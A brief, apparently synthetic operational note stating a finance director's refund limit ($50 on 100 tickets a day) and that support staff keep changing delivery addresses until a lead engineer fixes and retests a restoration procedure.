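The finance director can allow refunds of up to $50 on 100 tickets a day. Support workers continue to change delivery addresses until the lead engineer fixes the restoration procedure and repeats the test.
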